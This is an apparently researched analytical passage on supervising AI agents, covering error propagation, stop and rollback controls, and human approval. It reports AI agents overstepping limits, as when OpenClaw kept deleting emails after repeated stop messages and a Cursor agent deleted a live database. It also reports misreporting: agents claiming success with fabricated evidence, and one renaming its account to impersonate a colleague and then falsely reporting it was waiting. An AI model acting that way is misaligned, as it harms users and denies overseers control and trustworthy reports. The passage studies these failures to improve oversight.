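If a supervisor has a 17% chance of catching an error at each check, checking every five steps instead of every twenty should cut the average delay from 107 steps to 26. If the extra checks tire her until that chance falls to 5%, the delay goes back up to 97 steps, and she is interrupted four times as often. The average delay is k/c − (k + 1)/2, where k is the number of steps between checks and c is the chance that a check catches the error, so it depends mostly on the ratio of k to c. Checking four times as often gains very little if each check is less than a third as likely to succeed.

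Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. Errors are not equally likely at every step, since half of the failed Terminal-Bench runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7. If the first check comes at step 20, an error at step 7 has 13 steps to spread, compared with the formula's average of 9.5. This is a reason to check early in the run, soon after the agent has formed its plan and opened its first few files.

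The assumption that checks are independent is more seriously wrong. A user who never thought to ask how the agent recognises duplicates probably won't think of it at the next check either, and some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a 70% chance of being caught at each check, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. With a check every twenty steps, the average delay is 104 steps, compared with 40 if every error had the average 40% chance of being caught. The figures in the table are therefore probably too low. Many runs would also end long before step 100, and an uncaught error would then remain in the result and affect whatever people use it for.

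### Why later steps make repair more expensive

The number of steps is only a rough measure of the damage, because some steps do no harm and others build on the error. Suppose the agent deletes the second budget, then writes an index of the folder, and a colleague uses the remaining budget to draft a spending plan for both departments. Restoring the deleted file takes one click, but the index and the spending plan stay wrong. Somebody has to discover that both depended on the deletion, then correct them while keeping the parts that were right.

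*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a diagnosis of where agents break down on long tasks, describes the same process within a single run. An agent reuses its earlier tables, notes and partial edits as if they were correct, so its results can be consistent but wrong. As these materials become more complex, agents increasingly fix problems where they appear instead of rechecking their assumptions.

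*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest measurement of how errors follow one another. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with individual steps labeled in the first two areas. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time, or 11 to 14 times as often. In 84% of the failed runs in those two areas, the final step looked correct.

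Errors that cause further errors don't explain all of that jump. The comparison pools many runs, and a task that is too hard for an agent will produce wrong steps close together even if none leads to another. But a model that classified the mistakes judged that in the first third of a run, 58% were fresh errors rather than consequences of earlier ones, and that this share fell to 39% in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also rejects the textbook assumption that each step has the same independent chance of going wrong.

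Agents often have the information they would need to stop an error spreading. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. In 68 of them, the record of the run contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents that responded to a problem usually tried again or made a new plan, but this did not fully remove the original error in any run. Claude labelled these runs, and the researchers report no systematic human check of its labels, so the exact counts are uncertain.

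Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. To repair this, somebody would have had to tell the agent to ask again and also discover the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

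### Finding the step that went wrong

To fix more than the visible symptom, a person has to find where the error began. People can do this fairly consistently if they read the whole run. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). Few users have time for that, so the researchers tested six large models on the same task. The best of them identified the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half.

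*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. The models' accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

A repair can fail if the user places the error even a few steps too late. If the agent adopted the rule about names at step 12 and the user blames the first bad deletion at step 15, she may restore the folder as it was at step 14 and let the agent continue. This brings back the budget, but the agent still has the rule and will probably delete the budget again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, which the agent would have followed again.

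Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their annotated runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. They also had Scout choose the most promising of several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The method suits tasks that an agent can attempt several times without consequences, such as writing a program in a test environment, but not actions it can't undo, such as permanently deleting a folder.

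### Whether agents correct their own errors

Agents often correct their own mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of the successful Terminal-Bench runs had recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. A supervisor who interrupted at every wrong step would often have stopped an agent that was about to fix the problem.

That percentage leaves out the runs that failed. With those included, about 1,600 runs contained an error, and roughly 27% of them succeeded. Rahman and colleagues got a similar figure, 30.5%, though they describe it as only indicative, and most of their runs also came from Terminal-Bench. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on conversations that required several tool calls, and it did worse, fully correcting its errors in 14% of the runs that contained any. None of the 21 combinations of model and software that Zhao, Li and colleagues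 studied solved more than 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Current models are considerably better at such tasks, so a recovery rate from those runs probably understates what a model like Claude Opus 4.6 can do.

Recovery seems to depend heavily on whether the agent's environment reveals the error. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task in 72% of the runs with a mistake, because a failing test or an error message showed them what to fix. Agents doing computer-use tasks usually noticed something was wrong but recovered only 19% of the time, because they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. When nothing visibly broke, agents caught the first mistake by themselves in only about one run in seven.

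Self-correction therefore removes mostly the errors that are easy to detect. A larger share of the errors that reach the user will be silent defects, such as the inverted access check, and she may be less likely to catch any given error than when the agent made more mistakes of every kind. She is still better off because there are fewer errors in total, but a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would overestimate the share of remaining errors she catches.

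An agent's account of its own recovery also needs checking. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues examined, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, and in most of these it began doing so at or after the lock-in. A user who read only the closing message would think the agent had fixed its mistake.

Sometimes an agent's fix for a problem causes the damage. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find, and finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved, although the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, with weeks of computation in it.

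## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

A user who notices a problem in time still has to stop the agent, and one who notices late has to repair what it did. According to Premise 4, the means of doing either are weak. Of the 695 incidents Wang and colleagues classified, 81 involved users who could not easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. In 42 incidents, somebody tried and failed to stop the agent or pass its work to a person, and in 42, nobody could repair the harm. Some incidents fall into more than one of these groups.

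Slightly more than half of each group occurred at low autonomy. People in those cases were mostly trying to correct something a system had written, while people in high-autonomy cases were dealing with something the agent had done. In one low-autonomy case, Microsoft Copilot described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days.

### What each control does to a run

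A pause delays the agent's next step but keeps its context and plan, so the run can continue later. A redirect gives the agent a new instruction while it works. A stop ends the run. In a takeover, the user does the next steps herself, in the same files or on the same web page. Rollback is the only one of these controls that undoes what the agent has already done.

When the user presses the stop button, some of the agent's work may continue. A tool call may already have gone to another company's server, and a subagent may be halfway through its own job. The agent may also have started a background process, a program that keeps running without further instructions. The table shows what usually happens to each.

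| Control | Calls already sent | Actions still waiting | Subagents and background processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Usually finish | Wait with the run | May carry on, unless the pause covers them |
| Redirect | Finish before the model receives the new instruction | Change only if the model changes its plan | Follow the old instruction, unless the agent passes on the new one |
| Stop | May end on the user's machine, but an outside service still completes a request it has received | Disappear, if the stop covers the queue | May need a separate command |
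| Takeover | Usually finish, perhaps while the user is already working | Must wait, or they will collide with her changes | Must also wait |
| Rollback | Lose their effect, but only in the system that holds the earlier copy | Can still run, this time on the restored files | Can write over the restored files |

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, has unusually full documentation of what happens when a user sends a message during a run. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the message redirects the run by default. The software lets the current tool calls finish, then includes the message in its next request to the model. Users can instead set new messages to end the run or to wait until it is over.

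A full stop cancels waiting requests before the active run, because ending the run first would let the next request start. In a shared session, it cancels only what the person stopping the agent is authorised to cancel. The owner of the shared folder could therefore stop her own job and leave a colleague's request in the queue.

Subagents are harder to redirect, because a redirect goes only to the session's active run and the command for subagents lets the user see them but not steer them. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to kill background processes. A user who stopped an agent because she no longer trusts it may therefore have to tell that same agent to end the processes it left running.

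The same word can also mean different things in different products. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* lists a "stop" command for its Hermes agent that kills background processes, which OpenClaw handles separately. A user who switches between products could easily type "stop" without stopping the work they meant to end. In Anthropic's Claude Code, one key combination cancels the current response, and another, which the user must press twice within three seconds, kills background subagents.

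Even a stop that works leaves the job unfinished. If the folder agent copies each file to its new subfolder before deleting the original, an interruption leaves a spare copy. But if it deletes the original first, the file is lost if the agent is interrupted before it has written the new one. Letting the agent finish the current file is often safer than stopping it instantly, unless that file is the one the user wants to save.

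### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait, as it did in the experiment with scripted inboxes. The agent then removed more than 200 messages, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

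Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue was on her phone and the agent was running on a Mac mini elsewhere, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had killed all the processes on that machine.

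Her messages went through the same channel as her instructions, so the software had to distinguish commands to end the run from text for the model. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reproduces a reply on X claiming that "stop" alone would have ended the run, and that she should have repeated it if several tasks were queued. She never sent that word on its own. If the software treated her messages as text for the model, the model would have received them only after the current tool calls finished or, under an earlier OpenClaw default, after the whole run. A single call containing a loop could have cleared a lot of email in the meantime. This would explain what she saw, though nobody has published a trace that confirms it.

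About two days later, OpenClaw released a version that recognised more phrases as commands to stop a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and ignored punctuation at the end. The list now includes all three of Yue's messages. A message must still match a phrase exactly, and "stop deleting my emails" is not on the list. A frightened user is quite likely to type something like that, and the software would pass it to the model as a redirect. A stop button avoids this problem because pressing it can mean only one thing.

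It is less clear how much Yue lost. Wang and colleagues describe the emails as irreversibly deleted, but the commands in her screenshot refer to moving them to the trash. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, Gmail keeps deleted messages there for 30 days, and administrators of an organisation's accounts have another 25 days to restore them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Almost everything known about the case comes from Yue's posts, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it never happened. But OpenClaw's developers added her phrases quickly, which suggests that they saw a real fault in the stop control.

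After the incident, the agent saved a rule in its memory not to make bulk changes to email without approval. Yue's original condition had also been a typed rule. If the agent had only been able to read email, and a person had applied its suggestions, the inbox would have been protected whatever happened to that rule.

### Why other stops fail

Users are often on a device that can't stop the agent, and not only when the agent writes code. A German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it. Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, through a second device, an administrator or, in this case, the police.

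In other cases, people reach the right control, but the agent has already set off actions that the control can't reverse. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot that managed network faults kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians who had already left, so somebody would have had to contact them separately.

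Sometimes the only available control is too broad. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app from generic requests, Figma switched off the whole feature because it had no narrower way to prevent this. A manager who can only shut down every agent in the company has a reason to hesitate. If the platform that is deleting files from the shared folder also answers customers' emails, stopping it will interrupt those replies. She will want to be sure the deletions are a mistake before she does that, and they will continue while she decides.

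### How many agents have a stop control

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 widely used agents it covers. Four agents that ran autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to steer a run in progress.

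Ten of the 30 showed the agent's reasoning and a detailed trace of its actions. Six more showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed trace. Without a trace, a user may not know when to use the stop control.

The figures come from public documents as of 31 December 2025. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers did not test the agents, so a stop method they counted might fail as Yue's did, and a product might have one that its public documents don't mention. They invited the companies to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

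The counts are also nearly a year old. OpenClaw became popular only in late January 2026, after the cutoff, and rewrote its list of stop phrases within days of one embarrassing post. The figure of 20 out of 30 therefore describes the end of 2025, and the figure for current products could be much higher.

### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (February 2026), Huq, Wang and colleagues studied what people do when they can easily step in. They described 400 runs in which 20 people worked with a browser agent they could pause, override and resume at any step. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choosing.

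People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was repeating a failed action. They also stepped in when it ignored a requirement such as a price limit, or made a choice they hadn't thought to specify, such as the brand of toothpaste. Users may not mention a preference like that until they see the agent pick another brand. Users also took over before the agent had made a mistake, because it was bad at things like drop-down menus or because they feared an error they couldn't reverse. They did this particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat after earlier errors, so first-time users would be less likely to step in early.

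Huq and colleagues sorted the 20 people into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they acted and whether they returned control.

- Hands-off users almost never stepped in.
- Takeover users seldom stepped in but, when they did, it was usually late and they finished the job themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier, for short corrections, and consistently gave control back.

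The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and 20 people are too few to show how common each style is. How much of the work people did is also unclear. They averaged 1.6 steps per assigned task and 0.9 per task of their own, which implies about 500 human steps in total, but the paper gives the total as 1,476.

An agent that could predict when its user would want to step in could pause by itself. Huq and colleagues trained models to do this from the history of a run and a snapshot of the page. The best one was right about 85.3% of steps. A program that always predicts that the user will do nothing scored the same, because people stepped in at only about 15% of the steps in the test. On a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both missed interventions and false alarms, the best model scored 0.30 and the program scored 0. The models they compared with their own, such as GPT-4o and Claude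 4 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

They then built an agent that asked for help at the predicted moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier version. Only four of the 16 had used both, so much of the comparison is between different people. The ratings measured how useful the agent seemed, and the researchers did not report whether it avoided more harm.

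### What taking over requires

The runs in that study averaged seven to nine steps and lasted two minutes or less. A user who took over could see nearly everything relevant on one web page. Taking over halfway through the folder run would be much harder.

The agent and everything it started would have to pause, or the user and a subagent might move the same file. She would need to know which files the agent had already moved and which deletions were pending. Working this out takes time, as it did for plant operators. She would also need the same access as the agent, which she might not have when it works on a separate computer. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts.

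Returning control to the agent also takes care. Suppose the user moves the second budget back to where it belongs and presses "resume". If the agent's context still holds the old list of files, the agent may treat the file she moved as another misplaced duplicate and delete it. In the framework that Huq and colleagues use, the agent chooses each step using a history that includes both its own actions and the person's. An agent working in a file system has that history only if the software records what changed during the takeover and gives the record to the model. Takeover users avoid this problem by finishing the task alone, but they lose much of the time they hoped to save.

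### Ways to make an action reversible

Wang and colleagues argue that reversibility depends on what an action leaves intact, so designers cannot rely on an undo button added afterwards. For example, when a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files, it deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. The agent that deleted Nick Davidov's family photographs also bypassed the computer's bin. Stopping either agent after the deletion would not have restored the files, but iCloud still had copies of Davidov's photographs.

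People can prepare to reverse an agent's actions in several ways. A snapshot is a copy of files or a database at one moment. In a staging area, the agent prepares changes that take effect only when somebody applies them. With delayed execution, the system accepts the agent's request at once but carries it out later, so that people can cancel it. A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a purchase.

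Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, offers the first three. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes staged changes, which users can review as a list of differences and discard one by one before applying them. When someone deletes a database in Railway's dashboard, the company waits 48 hours before removing the data, which gives that action an intervention window it would otherwise not have.

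Each method has a drawback. Staging depends on somebody reading the list of differences, and reviewers miss a lot. A delayed deletion frees no space until the delay ends, so it would not have helped the agent that cleared a directory of results because it had run out of disk space. Restoring a snapshot also removes any correct work people did after it was taken.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work is discarded when someone restores a snapshot from before it. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. For a customer who uses all three schedules, the table shows the newest remaining backup from before an agent corrupted some records, depending on how long the corruption went unnoticed.

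| Time before somebody notices | Newest clean backup | Work lost by restoring all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Daily | 3 to 4 days |
| 15 days | Weekly | 15 to 22 days |
| 45 days | Monthly | 45 to 75 days |
| 100 days | None | No restoration possible |

The customer can reduce the loss by restoring only the records the agent damaged, but then she has to work out which ones those are. After 100 days, Railway would still have recent backups, but they would all contain the error.

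### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had run into mismatched login details and, by its own later account, decided to delete a storage volume to fix the mismatch. Crane, the company's founder, wrote that a single request to Railway had removed the database and all its volume-level backups.

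The token that the agent found on the user's computer had the broadest permission Railway offered, with access to everything in the account. Railway also offered narrower permissions, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The agent used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests, where deletion was immediate.

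Railway's staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made in the dashboard. Anyone who had tried the dashboard's undo button could reasonably have expected it to cover the agent's deletions too.

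Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that PocketOS had a 30-hour outage and recovered its data two days after the deletion. Crane had at first believed that three months of reservations were gone. Railway's account differs from Crane's on whether the agent destroyed the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had spread to them in a way that made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab does not specify which copy the company used.

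The case shows why recovery copies must lie outside the agent's permissions. Backups that the agent's token can delete protect a company against a broken disk, but not against the agent. The agent could not reach the copies at the other site because they were kept separate, which also meant that the customer could not see or restore them. In the shared folder, the agent may therefore be allowed to delete a file, but not to empty the bin, shorten the time that files stay in it or change the backup settings.

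Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* adds that Railway and PocketOS were working on better safeguards. Abdelwahab, who writes for Railway, claims that the problem can't happen again, which is probably right for this particular request. But an agent with the same token might connect to the database and overwrite every reservation with a blank. The delay would not apply, because Railway would receive no request to delete the volume, and PocketOS would need a clean backup to restore the data.

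### Actions nobody can take back

Rollback works on systems that the user or their provider controls. Once an action has affected somebody else, it may be impossible to restore the earlier state. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent exploring what it could do with a booking service removed another member, who had no connection with the agent or its user, from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place. Adding the person again would normally put them at the end of the list, and if somebody else had already taken the next free slot, moving them up would not recover it.

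Information is just as difficult to take back. A financial services company used an agent to reconcile accounts, and someone got it to export 45,000 customer records by disguising the request as routine administration. The company's system logged the export only after the data had left. Restoring a backup would not have undone the harm, which was that somebody else now had the records too.

Deleting a published message doesn't make the people who read it forget it. After a volunteer maintaining a software project rejected code from an agent built on OpenClaw, the agent researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Taking the post down would limit how many people read it. An apology would be a compensating action and might help, but it would also draw attention to the accusation.

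Lost time can't be restored either. When Amazon's Kiro agent deleted and recreated a working environment in December 2025, a cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. PocketOS recovered all its data, but its customers had spent part of a weekend without access to their bookings. The recovery would not have helped a traveller who had already rented a car elsewhere.

Actions like these are best controlled before they become final. A deployer can let the agent write an email but require a person to send it, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. A booking service could reserve a removed person's place for an hour in case somebody reports a mistake. The agent's user can't arrange that reservation herself, because it depends on the booking service, which may have no relationship with her.

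### Whether sandboxes and backups make late correction harmless

The strongest reply to premise 4 comes from engineers' ordinary practice. If an agent works in a sandbox, where it can't affect anything outside, and reliable backups exist, nobody needs to catch its mistakes as they happen. The user can let it run overnight, inspect the result in the morning and discard everything if it is bad. Frequent approval prompts would then waste time, and a slow supervisor would do no harm.

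This is right for much of the work agents do. A coding agent that edits a separate copy of a program can delete every file in that copy without hurting anyone. Lost data was also recovered in several of the best-known disasters, including the PocketOS database, Davidov's photographs and Jason Lemkin's data on Replit. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. It applies where deployers have not set up these protections or where the protections don't cover the task.

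Many deployers may not have set up sandboxes or similar isolation. The AI Agent Index found documentation of such isolation for only 9 of its 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. The figures come from public documents at the end of 2025, so some products may have had undocumented isolation.

Recovery also depends on people knowing it is possible, and at first neither Lemkin nor Davidov knew. A backup that nobody has practised restoring might still work, but the user may spend the first day believing everything is gone, and perhaps make things worse trying to recover it.

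The harder problem is that people usually use agents to change something outside the sandbox. An agent can draft email replies in isolation, but somebody eventually has to send them, along with any errors the reviewer missed. If the folder agent had worked on a copy, its owner could have compared the copy with the original before replacing the original. If she had approved the new version without noticing the missing budget, the sandbox would not have protected her any further, and she would have needed the original to still exist when somebody asked for the file.

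This reply is weakest for silent defects, because a backup has no effect until somebody decides to use it. The owner of a deleted database will look for a copy within minutes. But if a spending plan contains a wrong figure, the folder's backups may expire before anyone has a reason to open them, and by then the two departments may have spent the money.

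## Supervised and unsupervised deployments compared

An agent that sorts a copy of a folder overnight, with good backups, may do less harm than one that works on the live files while its owner clicks through approval prompts. But a supervisor can notice a wrong figure before anybody relies on it, which a backup cannot do. How often she notices depends on how she supervises and how much else she is doing at the time.

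### What experienced users do

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by number of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from one user message until it stops.

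Automatic approval may be rising because people stop checking the agent's work when nothing has gone wrong so far. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users are moving from approving each action to monitoring the work. New users who have to approve every command can refuse a bad one on the spot and rarely need to interrupt, while users who have approved everything in advance can correct the agent only by interrupting it.

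The interruptions are evidence against complete neglect, but they are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they appear to be. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. An interruption can also come after the damage is done. Both trends are averages over all users, so the people who interrupt more may not be the ones who approve everything.

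The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The same person might monitor an agent one day and neglect it the next. The regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Low stakes are a good reason to check less closely, but a lack of time is not. To distinguish monitoring from neglect, researchers would have to plant errors in automatically approved sessions and count how many users stopped the agent in time. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested only people who were answering prompts.

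Human oversight also decreases as tasks get harder. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of outside developers' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Less oversight does not necessarily mean carelessness. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

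Agents start some check-ins themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. A question like that would have settled whether Codex should prefer accuracy or recall when it chose a classifier. But an agent can't ask about an assumption it never recognised as a choice, such as how Codex's fallback handled random numbers.

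Manual approval has since become less common. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions now that auto mode, the automated check, is the default. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. The user then has to judge a run that is already in trouble and that she may not have been following.

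### Whether a person's approval prevents harm

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

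Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% included harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, which are probably a small and unusual part of the total. They don't measure the risk of an ordinary session or show which arrangement is riskier. The comparison also depends on how often the pipeline flags each kind of session, and Anthropic doesn't report those rates. The table uses invented rates to show how the order could reverse.

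| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

If the pipeline catches all the serious harm, manual approval comes out safer when automatically checked sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manually approved ones. The ratio could be that high if the pipeline also flags attempts that the automated check then blocks, since those sessions would add to the flagged total without adding harm.

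Users also choose their mode, and may choose manual approval for dangerous work. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions have more opportunities for severe harm. Some harmful actions in those sessions may also have run without a prompt, under a user's standing rule. Automatically checked runs, however, tend to last longer and so have more time to go wrong, which makes their lower figure more impressive.

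The comparison is good evidence that serious harm gets past manual approval, which the experiment with planted commands also suggests. But the comparison is poor evidence of how much safer the automated check is. Randomly assigning similar sessions to each mode and grading all of them would give a much better estimate. Neither study supports running an agent with no check.

People may contribute more by steering an agent than by approving its commands, provided they know the subject. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of coding sessions, users rated as experts in the task reached a verified success in 15% of their sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures adjust for the type and value of the work, but a model rated users' expertise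 from the same transcripts, so those who solved the problem may have looked more expert for that reason.

Each message from an expert also leads to about 12 agent actions, compared with about five for a novice. The people best equipped to supervise therefore check in least often relative to how much the agent does.

### One person and several agents

A supervisor who runs several agents gives each one even less attention, though most people don't do this yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that in one week of June 2026 about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* adds that the top 1% of its daily users regularly ran over 60 hours of agent work in a day. Sixty hours is equivalent to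 two and a half agents working nonstop for 24 hours, or six working through a ten-hour day.

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in a form equivalent to

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then spends on it. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term interaction "effort" because much of it is thinking, which nobody can time. Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. Each agent takes 5 minutes out of every 25, so one person can handle five. If the person also needs 5 minutes to work out what each agent has been doing, each takes 10 minutes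 out of every 30, and one person can handle three.

The original definition already includes those extra minutes. Olsen and Goodrich count regaining context as part of the interaction, and call it probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. An estimate of five therefore leaves out time that the formula is supposed to include. That time can be substantial for long runs, like those of the researchers interviewed for Atlas. If each agent needs an hour of review for every seven hours of work, the formula gives a limit of eight agents, but their supervisor would spend all her time reviewing.

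Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* in 2004, giving each participant 18 simulated robots to search a maze. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, the second figure rose to 9.1. An earlier attempt to measure neglect time, by starting robots and waiting for them to get stuck, had given values that were too high, because users stepped in earlier when they saw dead ends coming or didn't trust the robots to cope.

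With AI agents, the mistake can be in the opposite direction. A robot stuck behind a rock has visibly stopped, but GPT-5 kept writing web pages in the wrong folder for 17 steps after the error was locked in. Its performance had already dropped below any acceptable level, but the user would have seen nothing on the screen to show that the neglect time was over. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be much larger than the number whose mistakes she would catch.

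The formula also works best when the agents need attention at different times. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give an example of two coding agents that stop at once, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether a customer can combine two discounts. Their mathematical model shows that the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so scoring each agent's priority separately won't always find it. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it doesn't account for answers that get worse as the queue grows. Some businesses respond to a long queue by sending it fewer questions, which leaves the agents with the least supervision when the supervisors are busiest. At OpenTable, for example, managers can adjust the thresholds for passing cases from customer-service agents to staff when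 staffing is tight.

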